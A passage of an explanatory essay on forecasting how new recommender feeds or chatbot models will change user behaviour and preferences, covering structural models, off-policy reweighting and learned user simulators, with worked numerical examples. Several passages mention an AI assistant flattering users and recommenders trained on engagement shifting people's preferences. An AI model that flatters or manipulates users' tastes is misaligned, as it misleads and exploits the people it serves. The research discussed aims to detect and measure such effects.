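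Some forecasts are still correct. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that every set of payoffs that fits the data gives the same prediction when the new policy adds a known amount to the payoff of an option. If the company offers a one-off reward for clicking worth 0.5 in the units of *a*, the click rates of Tom and Ines both rise from 73% to 82%, and the company can predict this without knowing which of them it is dealing with. But the company must know the reward's value before it estimates the model. A fixed subsidy to firms that enter a market meets this requirement, but a subsidy of 10% of their entry costs generally doesn't, because its size depends on costs that the economist could estimate only by making assumptions. Predictions also remain reliable when a policy removes an option, as long as the remaining options lead to the same situations as before.

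Changes in what choices lead to are generally not safe. In the formula above, such a change alters the expected future. Its effect on behaviour depends on how much people like the different futures, which their past choices do not fully reveal. A new feed is a change of this kind, because a feed's policy is the rule for what follows a click or a skip.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that correct assumptions about the form of the payoffs make many forecasts reliable when the change is in circumstances people don't control, such as more volatile demand for a firm's product. But when the change is in the consequences of people's own choices, a restrictive condition must still hold. So a structural model might predict how users would respond if creators began to upload more unpredictably, but fail to predict how they would respond if the feed reacted less to clicks. The problem disappears if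 people don't look ahead at all, because the expected future then doesn't affect their choices.

The choice of assumptions has changed a model's predictions in practice. Kalouptsidi and two colleagues, including Scott, re-examined Scott's 2013 model of how American farmers decide whether to plant crops. The model assumed that some of the costs of switching land use were zero. They added data on the resale price of farmland, which should reflect what its owners expect to earn from it, and rejected that assumption. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting rise in the returns from crops, but they predicted opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, like the one a fertiliser tax might cause.

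A feed has no resale price, but deleting the app for good may play a similar role. Life without the app is presumably worth about the same to users whichever feed they left. If many more users delete it after a week of cat posts, the cat-filled feed is probably worse for them, even if those who stay click as much as before.

Where no such data exist, economists can report a range of forecasts. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops methods for calculating this range and for narrowing it with mild assumptions. When the company knew only that *k* lay between −2 and 2, its forecast for the feed that ignores clicks ranged from 50% to 88%. If the company had also assumed that nobody enjoys a flood of similar videos, so that *k* is at most 0, the range would have narrowed to between 73% and 88%.

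Forecasting whether people will be better off is harder than forecasting what they will do. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, warns particularly against expressing changes in wellbeing as percentages. A day that warms from 1°C to 11°C is 1,000% hotter in Celsius but 3.6% hotter in Kelvin, because the two scales put zero in different places. Researchers usually set the zero of wellbeing in a choice model wherever is convenient, so a claim that a new feed makes users 20% better off may reflect that choice of zero more than any change in the users.

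### How to tell Tom from Ines

The old log could not separate Tom from Ines because their belief *d* never moved from 0.5. Data from a second policy can separate them. Suppose the company once ran a feed that reacted half as strongly to clicks, explained this to its users, and they believed it, so that *d* was 0.25. Ines still clicked 73% of the time, while Tom clicked 82% of the time. The company can now solve two equations for Tom:

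*a* + 0.5*k* = 1 and *a* + 0.25*k* = 1.5,

which give *k* = −2 and *a* = 2. From these it can correctly predict that he will click 88% of the time on a feed that ignores clicks.

Technology companies often do something different. They give a random half of their users the new feed, don't tell them, and compare the two halves. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average, which is usually the hardest part of measuring an effect. But if Tom doesn't notice that his feed has changed, he still believes that *d* is 0.5 and still clicks 73% of the time. An analyst who uses the feed's true *d* of 0.25 will find that clicks didn't respond to it and conclude that *k* is 0. If some of the change gets through to him, the estimate will be too small instead of zero:

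| What Tom believes about the second feed | His click rate on it | The *k* the analyst infers | Forecast for a feed that ignores clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.25 (he knows) | 82% | −2 | 88% |
| *d* = 0.4 (he has half noticed) | 77% | −0.8 | 80% |
| *d* = 0.5 (he has not noticed) | 73% | 0 | 73% |

Adding more users to the hidden test would make the estimate more precise without correcting its error. The test correctly measures what would happen in the first weeks after a silent release, before anyone notices the change. It wrongly forecasts what people will do once they understand the new feed, or what they would do if the company announced it. To learn that, the company has to vary what people believe, for instance by explaining the feed to a random half of the users who get it.

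### What the models take for granted

Two policies are enough to find *a* and *k* only if the formula is right. Suppose Tom's dread is proportional to the square of *d* rather than to *d*. That formula fits his 73% and 82% just as well, but it predicts 84% instead of 88% on a feed that ignores clicks, and 27% instead of 50% on a feed that one click is sure to fill with cats. Marschak had the same problem with his tax and dealt with it by assuming that demand and supply were straight lines. The assumed distribution of the random terms also matters, and *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) notes that economists rely on it both to estimate the model and to forecast with it.

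This has been a practical problem for decades. Heckman describes structural estimates of how taxes and wages affect work as "sometimes absurd", and says that such results drove many economists away from structural models. But he also says that economists have since learned to do without many of the convenient formulas, and that models that pass basic checks against data from before a programme have done better when tested against experiments. He adds that every method makes assumptions about behaviour, and that some economists think they have made none because they haven't stated them. A third feed with a different *d* would at least let the company check whether its formula holds over the range it has tried.

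Structural models don't have to assume that people have perfect foresight or correct beliefs, although critics also object that the models suppose people are too rational. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021), for example, covers models of competition in which firms hold biased beliefs about each other. But researchers who allow for wrong beliefs can't use choices alone to separate what people believe from what they want. If Tom only half believed the company's explanation, so that *d* fell to 0.375 instead of 0.25, the same rise to 82% would mean that *k* is −4 and *a* is 3. He would then click 95% of the time on a feed he was sure ignored clicks. To separate beliefs from preferences, economists increasingly ask people what they believe, though users may find it hard to put a number on how a feed works.

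People may also anticipate a policy change. Dynamic models have to make an assumption about this, and Todd and Wolpin note that most treat a new policy as a surprise. Suppose the company announces a month ahead that its next feed will ignore clicks. A click now affects Tom's feed for only a month, which might halve his dread and raise his click rate to 82% before the feed changes. Comparing the weeks just before and after the release would then show a rise of 6 percentage points instead of 15. Anticipation is easier to handle than the other difficulties because the company knows the announcement date and can include it in the model.

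The most serious difficulty for an influence estimate is the assumption that preferences are fixed. This may be reasonable for a benefit or a tax, but a company can't assume it when estimating how much a feed will change people's tastes, because that sets the answer to zero. Structural economists would reply by modelling how tastes form. They could let *a* rise a little with each cat video a person watches, and treat the size of that rise as the fixed quantity to estimate. They would then be assuming that the way experience shapes tastes is fixed, rather than the tastes themselves, which may be more plausible.

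The size of the rise is hard to estimate from an ordinary log. People who have watched many cat videos click on more of them, but they may have liked cats all along. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe the same problem in studies of firms, where lasting differences that the economist can't see look like effects of past decisions. A hidden random test helps here, although it failed to reveal *k*. The company can show extra cat videos to a random group of users and measure any shift in their tastes, whether or not they know why the videos appeared.

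## Off-policy evaluation, which reweights the logs

A company that shows extra cat videos to a random group can measure the effect without a theory of why people like them. Off-policy evaluation extends this idea to logs the company already has. It works only if the old feed chose its clips partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice.

### Reweighting a small log

Suppose the old feed has two clips and shows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Over 1,000 views, A got 90 clicks from 900 showings and B got 30 from 100, for an overall click rate of 12%. The company is considering a feed that would show B 80% of the time.

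Each row gets a weight, which is the probability that the new feed would have shown that clip divided by the probability that the old feed would:

w = π′(s | h) / π(s | h).

The weight is 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 for A and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for B. The 90 clicks on A therefore count as 20 clicks and the 30 clicks on B count as 240, which makes 260 clicks in 1,000 views, or 26%. In this simple case the answer is the same as multiplying each clip's click rate by its new share:

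0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 26%.

The general argument is short. Someone with history *h* sees item *s* with probability π(s | h) and clicks with probability P(click | h, s). The average weighted click for such people, summing over items, is

Σ π(s | h) × [π′(s | h) / π(s | h)] × P(click | h, s) = Σ π′(s | h) × P(click | h, s).

The old probabilities cancel, leaving the click rate under the new policy on the right-hand side. Statisticians call the recorded probability a propensity, so the method is called inverse propensity scoring. *Recommendations as treatments*, by Joachims, London and colleagues, compares the method to tossing one biased coin to find out how often a coin with a different bias would land heads.

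The estimate is noisier than it looks, because most of it comes from only 100 views of B. Its standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18% to 34%. If the company had shown the new feed 1,000 times, the standard error would have been 1.4 points.

### Adding a behaviour model

The direct method uses a behaviour model instead of weights. Engineers fit the model to the log, use it to predict the click rate on each clip, and average the predictions in proportion to how often the new feed would show each clip. This gives a steadier estimate, but the model has to be accurate on the clips the new feed would show most, which are often those with the least data in the log.

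Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two methods for choices like these. The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method's answer and uses the weighted log to correct the model's mistakes:

estimate = direct estimate + average of w × (actual click − predicted click).

Suppose the model correctly predicts a 10% click rate for A but predicts 20% for B instead of 30%. The direct estimate is then 18%. The model predicted 20 clicks on B in the log, but there were 30, so the correction is 10 × 8 / 1,000, or 8 points, which brings the estimate back to 26%.

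The recorded probabilities can be wrong too. Joachims and colleagues note that most recommender systems filter the chosen items afterwards, for example to remove inappropriate ones, and that this can bias the estimates. Suppose the ranking program chose B 5% of the time, but a later filter replaced some showings of A with B, so people saw B 10% of the time. Using the recorded 5% gives B a weight of 16 instead of the correct 8.

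| Recorded probability of B | Model's click rate for B | Inverse propensity | Direct | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (right) | 30% (right) | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 10% (right) | 20% (wrong) | 26% | 18% | 26% |
| 5% (wrong) | 30% (right) | 50% | 26% | 26% |
| 5% (wrong) | 20% (wrong) | 50% | 18% | 34% |

So the doubly robust estimator needs either the model or the probabilities to be right, but not both. It also usually reduces noise, though less when clicks are rare. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) comes from the advertising company Criteo, where people click on roughly one display in a thousand. Even a perfect model can't predict which displays those will be, so subtracting its predictions removes very little of the noise.

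### What has to hold

Inverse propensity scoring gives the right answer on average if three things are true:

- Overlap: π(s | h) is above zero wherever π′(s | h) is above zero.
- No hidden common cause: among people with the same *h*, nothing missing from the log affected both what the old system showed and how people responded.
- Same response: P(x | h, s; π) = P(x | h, s; π′) for every *h* and *s* that the new policy would produce.

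When engineers reweight one choice at a time, as in the example, they also have to assume that the new policy wouldn't change who turns up or what histories they have.

If the old feed had never shown B, overlap would fail completely. The company could still estimate from the log that A would contribute 2 percentage points of clicks, but B could contribute anything from 0 to 80 points, so the company would know only that the new click rate was between 2% and 82%. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that the usual estimators can't evaluate new items, or items that a feed without any randomness never chose. Many real feeds just show whatever scores highest. Adding randomness means sometimes showing people worse recommendations, so companies are reluctant to do much of it.

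*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates hidden common causes with two treatments for kidney stones. A less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure looked better overall only because doctors had given it more of the easy cases. A feed avoids this problem if it picks clips with a random number and records the odds, because the person's traits can then influence the pick only through *h*.

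Chatbot logs often lack this protection, because users choose which model to talk to. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) deals with logs in which the same traits affect both that choice and how users judge the reply. For example, experts might pick the stronger model and also judge it more harshly. The paper proposes running a small randomised experiment to learn how people judge replies, and using the large log only to make the estimate more precise.

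Randomising the old policy's choices does not guarantee that people will respond the same way under a new policy. Bottou and colleagues studied the program that places adverts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and asked how it would have performed under a different setting "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They call this the isolation assumption and acknowledge that it is true only up to a point, since bad adverts can teach people to ignore adverts or drive them to another site. They recommend watching other measures alongside revenue, such as human judges' ratings of how relevant the adverts are.

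### When B fills the feed

Suppose people like B partly because it is rare, and that their click rate on it falls from 30% to 15% once it fills the feed. The true click rate on the new feed is then

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 14%.

The company expected its click rate to rise from 12% to 26%, but it rises only to 14%. The 1,000 rows of the log would have been the same whether or not interest in B was going to last. The confidence interval of 18% to 34% excludes the true rate, and a log 100 times as large would only narrow it to about 25% to 27%. A doubly robust estimate would be just as wrong, because its model of B's click rate would be fitted to the same rows.

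Engineers who suspected boredom could include in *h* how often each person had recently seen B. The same-response assumption might then be true, but there would be very little overlap. The chance that someone's last five clips were all B is one in 100,000 under the old feed and about one in three under the new one. If people's responses also depend on what they believe about the feed, a record of past clips doesn't capture the change.

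Yahoo's engineers faced a milder version of this problem on the company's front page. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used a log in which the page had picked its top story at random. The policy they wanted to evaluate kept the most popular story in place for a while, so a returning visitor would see it repeatedly. They suspected that people become less likely to click on a story the more often they see it, so they counted consecutive views of the same story by the same person as one view. The correction worked well, but to see that it was needed, they first had to have a simple theory about how users behave.

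### Long sequences

An influence estimate concerns the result of thousands of choices that a feed makes over months of use. Engineers reweight a whole sequence of choices by multiplying the weights of the individual choices. If the new feed is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, the sequence gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million.

Suppose the old feed picks one of two clips at random at each step, with equal probability, and the new feed always shows the first. A logged step then has weight 2 if the old feed showed the first clip and 0 otherwise. Only about one logged sequence in a million matches the new feed for all 20 steps, and each matching sequence has a weight of about a million. A company with 10 million logged sequences would be relying on about ten of them. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues,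 2022) lists this exponential growth in variance with sequence length among the method's known weaknesses.

A better estimator can't remove the problem without further assumptions. If people's behaviour at the end could depend in any way on the 20 clips they saw, then only matching sequences carry information about the new feed. With 700,000 logged sequences, there is about an even chance that none of them match, in which case no calculation could recover the answer. Any method therefore needs a minimum amount of data, which doubles with every extra step.

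The usual way around this is to assume that only a summary of the past matters. If responses depended only on the last three clips, for instance, engineers could estimate the effect of a long sequence by combining short stretches of many people's logs. *DOLCE* (2025), in its overview of the field, describes many estimators for sequences that rely on this kind of assumption. But the assumption is itself a theory of the user, and a risky one for estimating influence, because a slow change in taste is an effect of the distant past. The assumption allows for such a change only if the summary includes the user's taste, which the logs don't record.

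Rohde (2024), in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, calls it "ludicrously ambitious" to hope for estimates accurate enough to tell sequential strategies apart. A common shortcut is to credit each click to the recommendation that received it and treat every recommendation as a separate choice. Rohde finds this tolerable for clicks but much worse for sales or viewing time, which can't be credited to any one recommendation.

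Long lists cause similar trouble within a single step. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill ten places in order from 100 clips, so the old feed will almost never have shown exactly the list that the new one would. Engineers often respond by capping the weights. A cap of 5 lowers the estimate in the A and B example from 26% to 17%. Capping reduces the noise but counts too little of what the new feed would do differently, which is a serious fault when that difference is the reason for building it. Gilotte and colleagues examined the weights from one of Criteo's live tests. To detect an improvement of 1%, they needed a cap below 100 to keep the noise small enough, but a cap above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias.

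### Free text

A chatbot's reply is itself a long sequence, because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. A flattering assistant would almost never have written the same replies word for word as its candid successor, even when both make the same point.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gave to its answers to competition maths problems before and after one round of feedback. The average difference was only about 14% per token, but over whole answers the logarithm of the ratio averaged 142, which corresponds to a ratio of more than 10⁶¹. *VESPO* (2026) also treats plain reweighting of whole responses as impractical, because the variance grows exponentially with length. Both papers are about training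 models, but the same arithmetic applies to forecasting.

Researchers have tried several ways round this. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a pilot in which the policy to evaluate chose only a tool and a style for each reply, which left few enough options for the logs to cover. The pilot had to estimate the old system's choice probabilities with a fitted model, so errors in that model would carry over into the weights. The method also treats replies with the same tool and style as interchangeable. If the company evaluating the candid assistant labelled replies as "agrees" or "objects", the old assistant's objections to terrible plans would stand in for the new one's objections to ordinary plans.

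*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) matches replies by meaning instead. It pairs a limited number of old-model replies that people have rated with unrated replies from the new model, according to how close they are in meaning. It then uses the human ratings to correct an automatic grader, much as the doubly robust estimator corrects a behaviour model. The method beat the alternatives tested on synthetic and real tasks, and it doesn't need the probability of any reply. It does require that replies close in meaning get similar ratings, and that the old model has produced replies close to the new model's.

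Language models have an advantage over feeds here because engineers can run the new model on old prompts at little cost. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) therefore treats human judgement as the scarce resource. Engineers can generate fresh replies and score them with an automatic judge calibrated against people's ratings. This avoids the huge weights, but the calibration uses replies from older models. If the judge scores flattery too highly, a flattering model can come out ahead of a candid one that people would have rated higher. According to the paper, the absence of extreme weights also doesn't prove good coverage, since the log may simply contain none of the replies that the new model would usually give.

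*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model of the environment on logs from older agents and runs the new agent inside it, instead of reweighting the logs. This is close to using a learned user model.

Most of this work forecasts how well a model will do on a task or how people will rate its replies. A company could use it to estimate how people would rate the candid assistant's next answer. But reweighting can't currently predict whether they would still rely on the assistant after six months, because that depends on long sequences of free-text replies.

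### How the estimates compare with live tests

Early estimates were close to live results. Li and colleagues collected about 40 million events from Yahoo's front page over ten days in November 2009, when the page showed stories picked at random from about 20. They kept only the events where the random pick matched the choice of the policy they were evaluating. The resulting click rates, both for individual stories and for each day, were very close to those of real visitors served by that policy. They also compared three policies that learned as they ran. Because editors' rules affected the live results, they checked whether the ratio of estimated to real click rates was about the same for each policy. If it was, plotting one policy's ratios against another's would give a slope of 1, and the slopes they found were 1.02 and 1.11.

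Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the minimum score that an advert needed to appear above Bing's search results. From 22 million pages, they estimated how other minimums would affect adverts, clicks and revenue. At the same time, they ran one of those settings live, with a minimum about 18% lower, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. However, to match the isolation assumption, they assigned each page view to a setting without regard to who was looking, so nobody saw the lower setting consistently enough to get used to it. The result is good evidence that the reweighting works, but it doesn't show whether people would adapt.

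Criteo's results were much less encouraging. Gilotte and colleagues compared offline estimates with 39 live tests, which covered hundreds of billions of recommendations. They left out uncapped estimators because the confidence intervals would have been too wide to support any decision. They tried plain capping and three ways of filling in the part that capping removes. All three assume that people would have clicked at about the same rate on that part as on the rest.

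| How the estimator fills in what capping removes | Correlation with live results | Forecast improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| From the average over all displays | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| From groups of similar displays | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Separately for each display | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

The best of these is useful for choosing what to test, since it missed few real improvements, but it wouldn't justify skipping the test, because nearly half of the improvements it forecast were not real. *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar but more optimistic conclusion at Spotify. It found that careful offline estimates correlated well with live tests and could be expected to identify the best candidates for testing.

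The usual measures of prediction accuracy can do worse, because they don't estimate the effect of a new policy. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026), two versions of a Spotify playlist model had similar offline scores, but in a two-week test on millions of users, one got 0.75% more streams and 0.61% fewer skips. These gains were about as large as those from Spotify's last complete rebuild of the model. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) describes a test on the German shopping site OTTO with about 26.5 million impressions. Higher scores on a standard accuracy measure predicted more clicks but a smaller share of people buying.

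Live tests are noisy too, and *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026) found that they can pick the worse of two algorithms more often than offline estimates do. Two offline estimates from the same log tend to err in the same direction, so much of the error cancels when they are compared, whereas the two halves of a live test err independently. This cancellation helps a company decide which of two feeds is better, but it doesn't help in the A and B example, where the error comes from people's responses and affects only the feed that shows a lot of B.

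All these comparisons involve fairly similar systems, and they mostly measure clicks, purchases and listening over days or weeks. They are evidence that responses to single items often carry over between such systems over those periods. None tests a forecast of how a feed changes what people like.

### Explicit assumptions or a simulator

Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues at Criteo (2021) think the whole approach is impractical. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* gives the example of a shop with a million and one items and a log of a billion rows, spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of situation. In each situation, the old policy shows one item 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the rest. That leaves 10,000 random showings per situation for a million items, so most of them appear once or never. If the true click rate is 1%, about 100 of the items shown once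 will have been clicked. For a policy that always shows one of those 100 items, inverse propensity scoring estimates a click rate of 10,000%. The researchers would rather test new systems on simulated users, although they admit that the simulation is likely to differ from the real world and that it is hard to know when it is good enough.

Defenders of off-policy evaluation answer that an estimate of 10,000% at least makes the lack of data obvious, while a simulator would have returned a plausible number. Li and colleagues object that simulators introduce errors of unknown size. Joachims and colleagues similarly argue that if a method first models people's responses and the form of the model is wrong, its bias remains even with unlimited data. Bottou and colleagues faced this problem at Bing when tuning a setting meant to compensate for errors in the click model. They thought it unwise to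 choose that setting by simulating clicks with the same model.

Their confidence intervals also separate two sources of uncertainty. One part is wide when there are too few rows, and more of the same data will shrink it. The other is wide when the old policy rarely did what the new one would do, and to shrink it the company has to change what it randomises. An ordinary simulator doesn't show which remedy is needed. However, *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) lists badly calibrated intervals among the field's known problems, along with conclusions that change with the choice of estimator.

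The defenders are right that it is better to have assumptions in the open, and engineers can check overlap in the log. But a violation of the same-response assumption doesn't widen the interval at all, as the fall in interest in B showed. This is no argument for simulators, since one fitted to the same log would make the same mistake. Still, the method avoids a theory of the user only by assuming that users keep responding in the same way. Bottou and colleagues wanted to drop that assumption for advertisers, who change their bids when the system changes, so they needed to say how advertisers would react. They did this by structural estimation, assuming that advertisers are rational, know what to expect from each bid, and have time to settle after each small change.

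## Learned user models as forecasts of influence, and what they assume

Reweighting becomes unreliable over months of use because hardly any logged sequence matches what the new policy would do. With a learned user model, engineers can run the new policy on simulated people for as many steps as they want, but they get a forecast even when the log doesn't support it.

Researchers have often written simulated users by hand. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) thought realistic users were at least as hard to build as a good recommender, so they used deliberately simple ones to probe extreme cases. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts models of changing tastes borrowed from psychology or opinion research with models learned from data. Its main example of the learned kind is a 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues,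 which is also the clearest proposal for forecasting influence before release.

### From clicks to preferences

Carroll and colleagues want companies to estimate, before deploying a recommender, how it would shift people's preferences, judge whether those shifts are undesirable, and, if so, train the recommender to avoid them. The judgement and the training both depend on the estimate, which is hard to make because the logged data don't include preferences.

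In their setup, the recommender shows a slate *s* (a list of items) and the person chooses one item *x* from it. Each person has preferences *z*, which change over time and give every item a value. An assumed choice model links the two:

P(*x* | *s*, *z*) ∝ (share of *x* in the slate) × exp(β × value of *x* under *z*).

The number β measures how consistently people choose what they value. At β = 0 they pick at random.

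The training procedure has three steps:

1. A neural network reads a person's history and outputs a probability distribution over their current preferences.
2. The choice model combines this distribution with the next slate to give the probability of each choice.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the logged choice and adjusts the network.

Nobody supplies the network with anyone's true preferences. It learns to output whatever preferences make the logged choices likely.

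To forecast the effect of a new policy, the engineers first estimate a person's preferences from their real history. The new policy picks a slate, and the program draws a choice at random according to the predicted probabilities. It adds both to the history and repeats the process up to the chosen date. The forecast is the average of many such runs for many people. The old recommender may already have shifted the preferences of people in the log, so another network estimates what they preferred before that recommender had any effect on them.

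The preferences inferred from someone's behaviour depend on the assumed choice model. Suppose a woman sees equal numbers of cat videos and news clips and picks cats 73% of the time. With β set to 1, the model infers that she values cats one unit more than news. A year later she picks cats 88% of the time, and the model infers that the gap has grown to two units. But she may have become more decisive, doubling β, while her tastes stayed the same. Both explanations fit her clicks equally well, but they give different answers about whether the feed changed her preferences.

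Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce the same choices. They assume a choice model because the standard method for learning one alongside changing preferences requires those preferences to change linearly, which they don't expect of real people. In their experiment, preferences differ only in direction, not strength, which removes the ambiguity in the cat example. They also found that assuming the wrong choice model made predictions of held-out choices less accurate, so engineers could sometimes detect the mistake.

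A single choice model may not suit everyone. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) tested 14 rules that simulations use for how people pick from a recommended list, comparing the films each rule would select with two years of real ratings from 2,461 people. No rule was the best match for more than 26% of them. That figure somewhat overstates the variety, because several of the rules were versions of one another. The real people also had not seen the simulated recommendations. Still, giving each person their own best rule usually matched the real mix of film genres better than giving everyone the same one.

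### A test on artificial users

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on artificial users whose preferences they knew. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and a user values an item more the closer its direction is to their preference. Users' preferences start near 130° and drift towards ones that the users expect the coming slates to satisfy. Users also choose more consistently when their preferences are in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their preferences there.

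The models were fitted to 7,500 of the log's 10,000 trajectories, each ten steps long. In half of the trajectories, the old policy picked a random slate at every step, usually one dominated by a single kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mixture of all kinds of content 80% of the time and a random slate otherwise.

The network predicted the next step's preferences almost as well as an exact calculation from the artificial users' true rules. It also came close to reproducing how preferences drift under a purely random feed. The log didn't contain that feed, but Carroll and colleagues had chosen the old policies to resemble it.

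They then tried recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error. One kind maximised engagement, and it drove users to a single region far from where they began. The other, which was penalised for shifting preferences, maximised the sum of three scores: how much people value the items they choose, how much they would have valued those items with their original preferences, and how much they would have valued them with the preferences they would have developed under a random feed. The sum is high when people like the feed and it hasn't moved their preferences far.

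Carroll and colleagues trained each kind of recommender twice, once on the artificial users and once on the learned model of them. The table gives the sum of the three scores for each recommender.

| Recommender | Trained on | Learned model's estimate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Artificial users | 8.91 | 6.33 |
| No penalty | Learned model | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Penalty | Artificial users | 14.87 | 16.05 |
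| Penalty | Learned model | 15.15 | 15.52 |

Both penalised recommenders score well above both unpenalised ones in both columns, so a company using the estimates would have known which kind to prefer. The two penalised recommenders rank in a different order in the two columns, but their scores are close. The estimates are much less reliable as measures of how good each recommender is. The model overestimated the scores of both unpenalised recommenders, and its estimate for the one trained on it was more than twice the true score.

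The model's errors varied widely across the three parts of that score. It estimated engagement at 6.49, very close to the true 6.40. But it estimated the value of the chosen items, judged by the preferences people would have had under a random feed, at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. It therefore badly understated how far the recommender had shifted people's preferences.

Carroll and colleagues think "we can be hopeful" about real data if it comes from many diverse policies, as they expect it usually will. But half of their artificial log came from slates picked at random, and few companies have a log that varied. A company can have many past feeds without much diversity, because they were often designed for much the same goal. Carroll and colleagues also expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways, partly through beliefs about the world, and say this might take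 far more data to capture.

### Tests on real users

Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, tested a learned user model on a real product. New users of YouTube Music see a screen of artists and select the ones they like. The researchers fitted a model to logs of this screen under one policy. They then simulated a new policy that favoured artists people were likely to select, and YouTube later launched it. These are the changes relative to the old policy, with 95% confidence intervals:

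| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the launch results than the live experiment did, but the effects were small, and the simulated and launch intervals for selections both include zero. In a later comparison of three settings, the simulation ranked them correctly for artists selected but not for artists shown.

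Hsu and colleagues attribute the success to varied training data and a new policy that was not radically different from the old one. The forecast covered a single session with a new user. They inferred each user's tastes from what that user listened to in the following weeks, and held those tastes fixed during the simulation. The result is good evidence that a model can forecast what users select under a similar policy, but the study didn't test whether it can forecast changes in their preferences.

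Accuracy in predicting a user's next action is a poor guide to whether a simulator will get such an effect right. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators built on language models with a live test of two ranking policies on a large Asian shopping site. Two of the simulators predicted shoppers' next action in a session with nearly the same accuracy, 31% and 32%, but the first reproduced 19% of the real difference in click rates between the policies and the second reproduced 71%.

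### Where the fitted model enters the forecast

Writing out the probability of a trajectory makes it clear what any forecast of this kind assumes. Let *h*₁ be a person's history when the new policy starts, and *h*ₜ their history just before step *t*. The probability of a whole trajectory τ under the new policy is

P(τ; π′) = P(*h*₁; π′) × ∏ₜ [π′(*s*ₜ | *h*ₜ) × P(*x*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *s*ₜ; π′)].

The company knows π′(*s*ₜ | *h*ₜ), or can at least run the new policy to sample from it. It doesn't know who will be using the system or how they will respond. A simulation therefore uses

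P̂(τ) = P(*h*₁; π) × ∏ₜ [π′(*s*ₜ | *h*ₜ) × m(*x*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *s*ₜ)].

To forecast E[*y* | π′], the company takes the starting histories from the log and simulates trajectories under π′, using the fitted model m in place of the true response. If the outcome *y* is a preference or belief, the company also needs a function g(τ) that infers it from behaviour. Carroll and colleagues use the choice model for this inference. The forecast is the average of g(τ) over the simulated trajectories.

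For this forecast to be right in general, seven things have to be true. Reweighting needs the first three as well:

- Same response to the same history and item.
- Overlap, for whole histories as well as single items.
- No hidden common cause of what the old system showed and how people responded.
- Same people and requests: the new policy doesn't change who arrives, who stays or what they ask for, except in ways the model predicts.
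- No spillovers or retraining: one person's responses don't depend on what the system shows others, and π′ stays as it was in the simulation.
- Same link to the inner state: E[*y* | τ; π′] = g(τ).
- Dynamics that extend: m and g stay accurate beyond the period that the log covers.

The company also needs enough data to fit m well.

In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, most of these assumptions were true by construction. The artificial users reacted only to the slates they saw, never met each other and couldn't leave. The policies used only the recorded history and chance, and the choice model was correct. Overlap was the weak point, because a recommender that aimed every slate at the same sixth of the circle would produce ten such slates in a row. In the random half of the log, that would happen about once in 60 million trajectories. The overestimate of 7.17 against 3.36 therefore probably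 reflects the model's difficulty with unfamiliar histories. Real users would add other sources of error.

### How each assumption could fail for a candid assistant

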